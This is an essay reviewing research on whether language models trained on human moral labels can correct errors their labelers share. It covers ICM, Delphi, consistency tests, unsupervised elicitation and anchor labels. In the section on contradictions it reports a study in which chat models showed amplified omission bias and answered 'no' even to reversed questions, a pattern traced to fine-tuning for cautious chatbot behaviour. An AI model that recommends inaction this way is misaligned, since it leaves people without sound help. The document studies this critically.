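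On another task, the same method was no better than guessing. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM can bring out a concept only if it is already prominent in the model, and this preference was not. This limit matters for moral errors that most people share. Any model that has read a lot of human writing probably has a prominent concept of "wrong, according to most people", but "wrong, although most people think it acceptable" may be much less prominent.

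A model trained on ICM's labels also did better than one trained on human labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless (68.0% accuracy versus 65.5%). But each human training label came from one person, while the test answers were the majority votes of four people. The model trained without human labels therefore agreed with the group more often than the model trained on individuals' labels did, which is an improvement, but only over errors that the group does not share.

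### Results on moral datasets

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Companies turn base models into *chat models* by training them further to behave as assistants, usually with human examples and ratings.

They used 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Commonsense Norm Bank and 4,096 from ETHICS, covering every category except virtue. The table shows some of the ETHICS results. "Accuracy" means agreement with the crowd's labels.

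| Category | Model | Base model asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1, 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral, 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1, 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1, 70B | below 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1, 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1, 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral, 7B | 49% | 60% |

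Models fine-tuned on human labels agreed with the ETHICS answers more often than ICM's own labels did. When Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned models on ICM's labels, the gap closed on most tasks. On the Norm Bank, ICM reached at least 81% with all four models, and for three of them, fine-tuning on its labels slightly outperformed fine-tuning on human labels.

These three models predicted the Norm Bank's human labels slightly better than models that had trained on such labels. This shows that base models already contain much of what people think about everyday morality. It doesn't show that the three models surpassed their human teachers, because any correction a model made would have been scored as an error, as in the weak-to-strong results on ETHICS.

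The comparison is also uneven. Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the human labels but used base models for ICM, so the two groups differ in their earlier training as well as their labels. A fairer test would fine-tune the same base model separately on each set of labels.

### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also used a test whose answers did not come from annotators. Delphi's developers, who trained that model to predict moral judgments, had built the test from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The test combines 38 rights with 213 kinds of people, such as women, homeless people and people from North Korea, to make 8,094 statements. A model fails on a statement if it denies that the group has the right.

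On average, the base models failed on 11.97% of the statements and the chat models on 9.85%. With ICM, the failure rate was 4.1%. The improvement was greatest for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

This is better evidence of correction than agreement with the Norm Bank, because a common prejudice would count as a failure under the declaration. But the correct answer to every statement is "true," so a model that always said "true" would get a perfect score. The statements are all compatible with one another, so the rule against contradictions doesn't stop ICM from giving them all the same label. When Wen and colleagues removed that rule from the chatbot task, ICM almost always gave everything the same label. Some of the improvement on the rights test may come from the same tendency. Researchers could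 check by adding false statements, such as "wealthy people should have the right to imprison their debtors."

The test's wording causes another problem. Half of the statements are about how the world is ("poor people have the right to own property"), and half are about how it should be ("poor people should have the right to own property"). A model might deny the first kind because a government violates the right in practice, which is a factual judgment rather than a prejudice. All the models failed less often on the "should" statements.

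A model can also affirm equal rights yet favor some groups when it has to choose between people. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine language models four kinds of ethical dilemma involving protected characteristics, across 50,400 trials. Every model showed significant biases, though the favored groups varied by model and dilemma. Open-source models tended to favor marginalized groups more strongly.

### Delphi's record

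Delphi is useful for comparison because it learned directly from the Norm Bank's human judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports failure rates on the rights test for Delphi and an improved version, Delphi+.

| Wording | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| "have the right" | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| "should have the right" | 0.19% | 0.14% |

Delphi's failure rates were lower than the average for the models that labeled their own data. The systems differ in size, design and the way they answer, so this doesn't prove that human labels work better. But it counts against the idea that a model can avoid human prejudice only by doing without human labels. The Norm Bank included material that taught Delphi to recognize biased remarks.

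Delphi may not have corrected its teachers either, because its annotators might have affirmed every right on the list if asked. To show a correction, researchers would have to ask the annotators about the same statements and find cases where Delphi was right and most annotators were wrong.

Under the "have the right" wording, Delphi still failed on 6.07% of statements about socioeconomic groups, but on none about gender or sexual orientation. To build Delphi+, the researchers took about 78,000 questions that people had asked Delphi online, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid at least three annotators to correct the answers to each. After these corrections by human teachers, the failure rate on socioeconomic groups under the same wording fell to 2.02%.

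Delphi also made mistakes that hardly any of its teachers would have made. It called genocide wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel," but said it was okay "if others don't see it." Kilov and colleagues cite other research in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic errors that people rarely make. Small changes in wording could also reverse the models' verdicts, even when the moral content stayed the same. A student can therefore remove some of its teachers' mistakes and get a high average score while adding mistakes of its own.

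### Testing for contradictions

Logical consistency is another standard that annotators don't supply. If a model gives incompatible answers to two versions of the same question, at least one answer is wrong. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on this standard in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and found that the models were less consistent.

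The first of their four studies gave 22 problems to 285 Americans and four chat models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine problems set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. On these, the models usually recommended doing nothing, even when action would help more people. People also have this bias toward inaction, called omission bias, but the models' bias was stronger.

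A second study, with 474 people, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no," even when the rewording reversed what "no" meant. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help. The people in the study did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

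Answering "no" to both questions about the roommate is a mistake on any moral view. But preferring inaction is a mistake only if the difference between acting and not acting deserves less weight than the models give it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had both biases strongly, while the base version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Maximilian Maier, one of the study's authors, concludes that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

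The omission bias more likely comes from raters rewarding caution in a chatbot than from averaging, as described in the earlier omission example. Averaging over human writing should have affected the base model as well. Raters may think it safer for a machine to advise against acting, even when they would act themselves. If so, the model learned what people like to hear from an assistant, which can differ from what they believe is right.

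In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments, the chat models agreed with the Norm Bank more often than the base models did. Together, the two studies suggest that the same kind of training can make a model both agree more with human moral labels and contradict itself more.

All the models Cheung and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies of people. The models avoided causing direct harm, but like people they also often judged inaction immoral, so they did not simply prefer doing nothing.

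Comparisons like this also depend on the format of the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments do not hold up. If a researcher asks each question in only one format, the results may reflect that format.

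Even a model that passed every consistency test might not give good advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. If most writers express a prejudice consistently, a model could learn to express it without contradicting itself.

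### Why popular advice can still be wrong

People often like moral advice from AI. Maier mentions a study in which people rated a language model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In the first of two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, 590 assessors compared answers to 12 published moral scenarios. The answers came from six language models and a group of people without training in philosophy. The assessors judged which answer better identified the morally important facts, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a clear conclusion and recognized what further information would help.

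No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of these questions, although the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, in identifying the important facts, which corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons with the human answers.

But the assessors come from the same kind of population as the people who label moral data, so they are likely to share their errors. Suppose again that 80% of people wrongly excuse harmful omissions. Most assessors would disagree with advice from a model that had corrected this error, and would probably rate it lower than well-written advice that repeated the error. Companies also train chat models on ratings of this kind, so a high rating partly shows that the training worked.

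Ratings of moral advice may depend on who raters think wrote it as well as on what it says. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read moral judgments by humans and by two versions of GPT-3.5 and guessed which were which. Their agreement with a judgment depended partly on whether they believed a machine had written it, so such studies don't measure moral quality alone.

Still, ratings have some value. A reader who studies a good argument may notice a fact they had overlooked and change their mind. A study could record people's verdicts before and after they read the model's reasons, then check whether any change lasts. But a persuasive bad argument can also have a lasting effect.

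The results also depend on the scenarios. Those in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment came from published work, so the models may have seen them in training. The scenarios also already highlighted the important facts. The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the important facts with irrelevant detail, and several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the important ones.

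### What the model has already read

A model that correctly disagrees with its annotators may be repeating a better judgment from its pretraining data. This is called *pretraining leakage*.

The simplest concern is that a model may have seen the test during training. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the papers they surveyed used fixed sets of cases, and they warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available ones. ETHICS, for example, has been public since 2020. Wen and colleagues give several reasons to think such exposure explains little of ICM's success on their own tasks. Among them, the Llama base models scored close to chance on those tasks when asked directly, and the researchers had changed the format of two of the datasets. The first reason is weaker for moral data, because the larger Llama base model already scored about 75% on the Norm Bank without ICM.

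Leakage can also happen when the test is new. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of the most widely translated documents, and many authors have defended its principles. A model that affirms the rights of homeless people may have learned to do so from those authors. In this sense, ICM still relies on human teachers, but they are everyone who wrote the training text rather than a few thousand paid annotators.

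If the aim is only to catch annotators' mistakes, a model that uses a good argument against a common prejudice is useful even if the argument came from its training data. But such a success would not show that a model can correct an error that appears throughout that data.

We also can't assume that a model will pick the better view from what it has read. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are. On those benchmarks, truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, about half the statements are true, and every question has a definite answer.

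The researchers built datasets without these features, and every method they tried did worse. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the prompt was about facts.

Another of their datasets mixed answers to mathematics problems with political value judgments. The researchers wanted the model to be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. In this method, the model labels examples, then labels again over several rounds, using its earlier labels as a guide. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that this method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

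Even if the liberal answers were mostly right, as some readers will think, the method reached them by finding a prominent pattern in the model and applying it to every question, not by weighing the arguments on each one. A model trained on the writing of another period might have a different pattern, and the same procedure would give answers based on that one with equal confidence.

One could measure leakage by training two copies of a model from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without any criticism of a particular prejudice. Both copies would then learn from the same prejudiced labels. If only the first rejected the prejudice, its correction must have come from the criticism in its training text. Removing every relevant passage would be hard, because criticism of a prejudice can take the form of a novel or a personal letter.

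### A test that uses hindsight

Researchers could do something similar by training a model only on texts from before a moral change, asking it about the practice in question, and comparing its answer with the later view. For example, they could ask a model trained only on texts written up to 1958 to judge marriage between Black and white people, which very few Americans approved of at the time. Later opinion can be wrong, but the model could not have learned it from its teachers.

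A fair test would need to include common views that later generations kept, because a model that always rejected the majority view would otherwise appear to predict every moral reversal. It would also need to include causes that gained support and then lost it. In the early twentieth century, many reformers considered compulsory sterilization progressive, and a model that simply extended the trends of its time might have endorsed it.

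Researchers must also ask the model for a moral judgment, not just a forecast. Forecasts are easier to score, but a model can correctly predict that people will come to accept something by projecting a trend in opinion, without judging whether they should.

ProgressGym, a set of benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, draws on nine centuries of text, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. It includes language models adapted to each century, and one of its tasks is to predict how values will change. But the historical models began as versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Further training on old books may make a model write in a Victorian style without erasing what it learned about the twentieth century. If the model predicted a later view, it might just be repeating what it had learned from modern text.

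Training from scratch on dated text avoids most of this problem. The Ranke-4B project has built models this way, with cut-off dates starting in 1913. Later ideas could still get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalog. Much less text survives from earlier periods, so these models are weaker than modern ones. If one of them repeated the prejudices of its time, researchers could not easily tell whether a more capable model would have done better.

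A success would also need careful interpretation. Writing from before the abolition of slavery includes the Germantown protest of 1688 and many later attacks on slavery, so a model that condemned slavery after reading them would not have discovered anything new. But if it had picked those arguments out of a much larger body of writing that accepted or defended slavery, it would have corrected most of its teachers.

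## What would let a learner correct an error that its teachers share?

When most teachers misjudge a kind of case, their labels on those cases lead the student to the same mistake, and collecting more of those labels makes the mistake worse. A correction has to come from somewhere else, which could be from the teachers' verdicts on other questions, from people elsewhere who disagree with them, from facts they didn't know, from research on bias, or from a few verdicts that there is special reason to trust.

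### Conflicts with the teachers' other judgments

People sometimes change their judgment about a case because it conflicts with something else they believe. The philosopher John Rawls turned this into a method called *reflective equilibrium*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from *considered judgments*, which people reach when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. They then look for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one of them, and they continue until the principles and judgments agree.

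In a *narrow* equilibrium, the principles mostly summarize the judgments a person started with, so a shared prejudice would survive as a principle. A *wide* equilibrium also takes in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. Any starting judgment can be revised, however confident people were in it, so if reflection alone can correct shared moral errors, it does so by seeking a wide equilibrium.

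The philosopher Norman Daniels added the condition that background theories should rest partly on judgments other than the ones they are meant to support. This matters for machines too, since a student could easily break the rule. Suppose it infers from its labels that harmful omissions are less serious than harmful acts, then checks the labels against that principle. The two will agree only because the principle came from the labels.

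Rawls also suggested setting aside judgments that people hold without confidence. In the encyclopedia's example of how this would backfire, someone on the far right may feel a weak, confused attraction to equality, and discarding it would remove the belief most likely to change their mind. Datasets that keep only cases that annotators agree on carry a similar risk.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares training language models to Rawls's method. The text a model first learns from corresponds to people's unrefined intuitions, and the examples and ratings people supply later correspond to considered judgments. If so, the raters do the filtering, and they will not filter out a mistake that most of them share.

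### When should a principle overrule a verdict?

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) treats moral theory as a kind of curve fitting. When measurements are noisy, a simple curve that misses a few points usually predicts better than a wiggly curve drawn through all of them. In ethics, intuitions are the measurements and moral theories are the curves. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should rely on what seemed plausible beforehand, which may include a preference for simple theories.

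In an invented example, teachers judge ten kinds of marriage between adults, each crossing a different social line, such as income, occupation, home region or race. They approve of every kind except marriage between races. The rule that any two adults may marry fits nine of the ten verdicts, while a rival rule that adds an exception for race fits all ten.

Suppose the plain rule seemed 20 times as plausible before anyone looked at the verdicts, because it is simpler and an exception could have been made for any of the ten lines. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, the tenth verdict favors the exception by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The plain rule still wins, by 20 to 9. The result depends on how reliable we think the verdicts are:

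| Chance that a verdict is right | How strongly the tenth verdict favors the exception | Which rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | Plain rule, by 8.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | Plain rule, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | Exception, by 5 to 1 |

So a student could reject a verdict that nearly all its teachers gave, using only their other verdicts and a preference for simple rules, but it would first have to treat the teachers' verdicts as fallible. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, since it rewards the student for matching every label, including the tenth.

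### When the prejudice is coherent

Now suppose the teachers also approve of separate schools, neighborhoods and restaurants, as many white Americans did in 1958. The rival rule becomes "treat people alike, except that the races should live apart," and four verdicts support the exception instead of one. If errors in the verdicts are independent, the four together favor the rival rule by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1, which far outweighs the simpler rule's head start of 20 to 1. The learner therefore adopts the prejudice, because the teachers applied it consistently.

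Beckstead replies that the errors may not be independent. He imagines a compass whose readings scatter evenly around north, so that enough readings reveal where north is. If someone resets it to favor whichever way it happened to point once, further readings converge on the wrong direction. Four verdicts that come from one prejudice are like four readings from the reset compass. They should count roughly once, so the odds return to 9 to 1 and the plain rule wins.

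I find this convincing about segregation, but it relies on knowing that the four verdicts share a cause unrelated to the truth. A segregationist would say the common cause is a moral fact that all four reflect, and the verdicts fit both explanations.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, they argue that people recognized slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with the idea of innate human rights, and that a model searching for coherence could make similar discoveries. But a person could also remove that inconsistency by rejecting innate rights, and the resulting view would be coherent too. John C. Calhoun, a leading defender of slavery, did this in an 1848 speech to the US Senate, where he called the idea that all people are born free and equal a dangerous error.

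Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence may settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the search starts from a pretrained model, whose training data makes most false systems improbable. This answer works better for conspiracy theories than for prejudices that are common in much of the written record. They leave open whether there is only one best equilibrium. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that there is. It uses Internal Coherence Maximization, the label search described earlier, to infer the values of different personas, on the theory that a persona's position on one issue constrains its position on others. Several conflicting outlooks can each be coherent in this way.

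### What searches for consistency actually find

Even where the truth is consistent and the error isn't, a search for consistency may find something else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied a method called contrast-consistent search, which tries to extract what a language model knows without using any labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, makes one copy that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No," and records the model's internal activity on each. It then trains a probe on this activity to give each copy a probability of being true. For each question, the probe tries to minimize

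loss = [P(yes) − (1 − P(no))]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe rules out one answer. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would behave like this.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can score perfectly by sorting the questions into any two groups. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for every question in one group and 0 for every question in the other, with the reverse for "No," both terms are zero. A probe for "most people approve of this" would therefore score as well as a probe for "this is right." The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training finds them.

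In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Label-free methods that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50% accuracy, which is chance, and often sorted the prompts by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review, and the methods learned to predict her opinion. A moral learner could go wrong in the same way if the prevailing opinion is more prominent in the model than the better one.

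Canavan and colleagues later found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. They had models pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Combining many probes sometimes helped, as did adding correct labels from much easier questions, but neither was reliable.

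Qiu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult math problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing, then had a tiny model judge them. The tiny model assigned higher probability to the wrong solutions when it scored each one separately, but the honest solutions scored higher when it measured how well solutions to about five related problems predicted one another. The researchers suggest that a deceptive argument has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with correct work on related problems. A widespread moral prejudice is harder to detect this way, because people have had generations to make their other beliefs fit it.

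*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that language models gave inconsistent moral answers up to 78% of the time in the most extreme settings, even when the scenario and the school of ethics stayed the same. The study used only a few scenarios, but if a model is this unstable, we can't learn much from a conflict between two of its verdicts.

### Teachers who disagree

An error that nearly everyone in one society makes may be rare elsewhere, so a learner with more varied teachers might do better than any one of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for a model outperforming the best of the experts who produced its training data.

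They first proved that a perfect imitator can't outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to answer each question. It gives each answer as often as the experts do, so its performance is their average. The imitator improves if it always gives its most probable answer. Programmers do this by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely answers. Suppose each of many chess players finds the best move in 40% of positions, and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. A model that copies their frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model finds it almost every time.

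Zhang and colleagues trained models on online chess games between players below a given rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at low temperature, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers found less variety in the stronger group's moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Presumably, 1500-rated players fall short of 2000 mostly because they miss the same things. The researchers stress that their results show the removal of errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

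*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what lets a model outperform its teachers. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When the experts' mistakes were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts was right about more than 80%. But the researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them can fail.

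A model can still succeed through *skill selection* if experts write more about the subjects they understand. With two experts, the one who is more accurate on a question must also tend to write more about it. The model then doesn't need to identify the more accurate expert, because the better answer is already more common in its data.

On moral questions, this condition may fail. Suppose one group judges a practice correctly 90% of the time and another only 20% of the time. If they supply equal numbers of labels, 55% are correct and the majority is right. If the second group supplies 70% of the labels, only 41% are correct. The first group has to supply at least 43% of the labels for most of them to be correct. But how much a group writes about a practice can depend more on its power than on its understanding. Enslaved people in the American South knew more about slavery than anyone, yet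 several states made it a crime to teach them to read.

Adding other cultures helps when their errors differ, but slavery was legal in a great many ancient and medieval societies, and a pool drawn from all of them would probably have accepted it. The student would then need to recognize which dissenters to trust, even when they are few. Some signs are at least observable:

- **Experience.** People who live under a practice often know things about it that others don't. They also have a stake in the verdict, but so do the people who profit from it.
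- **Cost.** Someone who condemns a practice they benefit from is less likely to be rationalizing. Quakers who freed the people they had enslaved gave up valuable property. But people also make sacrifices for terrible causes.
- **Direction of change.** If people who hear both sides move from one view to the other much more often than the reverse, that is some evidence for the view they move to. It is weaker if one side is simply more persuasive or more fashionable.
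- **Track record.** Beckstead notes that John Stuart Mill was ahead of his time on slavery, the position of women and the welfare of animals. Yet Mill also defended despotic rule over peoples he called barbarians, so being right about several reforms did not make him right about empire.

Researchers could test whether these signs distinguish past dissenters whom later generations vindicated from those they condemned, such as advocates of compulsory sterilization. The student would then be learning from verdicts we already trust.

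### Errors that rest on false beliefs

Some moral mistakes are factual mistakes. Into the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, partly because many believed newborns couldn't feel pain as older patients do. Better evidence about pain changed the practice without anyone having to change their mind about whether hurting babies is wrong.

A student could make the same correction if it separated the factual question from the moral one. Suppose 80% of teachers believe that newborns feel no pain, and 10% of them condemn the surgery, compared with 95% of the other teachers. Then 27% of all labels condemn it (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95), and a student trained on the labels will call it acceptable. But suppose researchers instead ask all the teachers whether they would condemn the surgery if newborns did feel pain. If they all answer as the better-informed teachers do,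 95% will condemn it. The student can then learn from medical research that newborns do feel pain, and conclude that the surgery is wrong.

This could correct an error that every teacher makes, which averaging can't. Abreu and colleagues describe a similar process, *skill generalization*, where a model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. For example, one person may know how newborns respond to surgery while another holds the relevant moral principle. In their setting, though, those questions never appear in training. If the teachers have already labeled the surgery "acceptable" thousands of times, training strongly rewards the student for repeating that answer instead of working it out. It may be better to leave those labels out and train only on the conditional verdicts.

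It isn't always clear which part of an opinion is the value. Beckstead mentions that typical Americans believe foreign aid takes up about 20% of the federal budget and would prefer about 10%, while the true figure is under 1%. If they value spending 10%, correcting the fact turns a demand for cuts into a demand for a more than tenfold increase. If they want half of whatever is being spent, they would still want cuts. Finding out which they want requires telling them the true figure and asking again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal to vary how much survey participants know, described earlier, would do this.

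Better facts may also change people's moral views less than one would hope. Beckstead cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people tend to reach moral verdicts through unconscious emotional processes and look for reasons afterward. Someone who defends a practice because "animals don't feel pain" may find another excuse once that one fails. Conditional questions can expose this, because such a person would defend the practice whether or not they assumed that animals feel pain. The error then lies in the person's values, and no fact will remove it. The dispute over omissions may be like this, since James Rachels and Warren Quinn could agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about its morality.

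### Correcting for known biases

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using AI to correct errors in moral judgment caused by ignorance, confusion and bias, with the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. To correct for bias, it is often better to measure the influence of a feature such as race and then remove that influence than to hide the feature from the student.

The earlier example of a prejudiced teacher shows why. The correct rating was 3*h*, but the teacher's was 4*h* + 2*t*, where *h* stands for serious harm and *t* for membership of an unpopular group. When the two were correlated, a student that wasn't given *t* learned 5*h* and had an error of 4. A student that is given *t* will learn the teacher's rule exactly. If we then set *t* to zero for everyone, the student's ratings become 4*h* and its error falls to 1. This removes the prejudice, even if every teacher shared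 it, and leaves only the exaggeration of harm.

The calculation works because someone decided that group membership doesn't matter morally. The same procedure would remove the influence of *h* just as easily. The decision is easy for race, but people disagree about other features. When kidneys are allocated, for example, some people think it matters whether a patient has children to care for or has damaged their own health by drinking, and others think counting these things is unfair.

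Psychology can inform such decisions without settling them. Brain scans show more emotional activity when people consider pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they consider diverting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer argues that we evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, and that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. The second claim is a moral premise, though few would reject it. Someone who thinks pushing the man is worse can accept that premise and still point to another difference, such as that pushing him uses him as a means.

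Beckstead's more cautious lesson is that we should be especially suspicious of a verdict that a known bias would explain, even if we feel sure the bias didn't produce it. In the curve-fitting example, this means treating that verdict as less reliable instead of deleting it, so that a wider principle can overrule it more easily. A student could treat verdicts about omissions this way without first deciding whether the distinction between acts and omissions matters.

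An *ideal observer* is a judge corrected for every distortion at once, whose verdicts would show no ignorance, self-interest or inconsistency. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu propose an AI modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. Their advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would also take the user's principles and values into account. That respects people's autonomy but limits what the advisor can correct. It could tell users that a verdict doesn't follow from their principles, but a mistake in the principles themselves might remain.

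Nobody can collect labels from an ideal observer, so researchers would have to extrapolate from the verdicts of people who are somewhat better informed or less partial than usual. If verdicts keep moving in one direction as people learn more, researchers could reasonably guess that they would move further. If the verdicts split into two stable groups, the method gives no single answer.

### A few trusted verdicts

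In the two-worlds example, the same labels fitted a world where most teachers were wrong about omissions and one where they were right. A few anchor labels could be enough to distinguish the two. Suppose we start at even odds, and the anchor labels come from judges who are right about omissions 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. One judge's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1, and three that agree give 729 to 1. The student could then apply the answer to every omission in its data, even if there are many thousands.

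The saving depends on the errors having a simple structure. Li and Cai showed that the number of anchors needed grows with the number of separate uncertainties they must resolve. A learner can infer little about how to treat animals or strangers from verdicts about omissions, so each suspected error may need its own anchors. Someone also has to suspect the error or sample widely enough to come across it.

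The judges may share the public's mistake, which is a harder problem. Suppose that judges make no random errors, but that if omissions are wrong, there is a 30% chance that a whole panel has absorbed the public's leniency, and if omissions are acceptable, there is a 5% chance that the whole panel is too strict. A panel that agrees with the public is then evidence for the public's view by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.3, or about 3 to 1. A panel that disagrees is evidence for the opposite view by 0.7 to 0.05, or 14 to 1. A hundred more labels from the same panel wouldn't change either ratio, so a second panel with a different background would help more.

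Philosophers may not be the best judges, since they showed the same order and wording effects as other people, and those who specialize in ethics were split almost evenly on killing and letting die. Ordinary people might do better if they had time, relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and if the panel included people the practice affects. Such a panel would be doing something close to wide reflective equilibrium as a group. Its verdicts would be expensive, but a student needs only a few of them as anchors.

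Another option is to train the student only on easy cases, where nearly everyone is confident and has no known reason to be biased, and hope that it extends what it learns to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this outside ethics. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. The probe scored 0.87 with a large model and 0.67 with a smaller one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in ethics, the right answer to every easy case is also the popular one, so a student that learned to predict popular opinion would get them all right.

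Telling the two apart requires some anchors where popular opinion was wrong. For example, a student could learn from the verdicts people gave on slavery or interracial marriage before opinion changed, paired with the verdicts we now accept. It might learn what such mistakes have in common, such as ignoring the testimony of the people harmed, or it might only memorize which causes won. One way to check is to leave a whole reform out of the anchors, and as far as possible out of the student's earlier training data, and see whether the student can infer it from the others.
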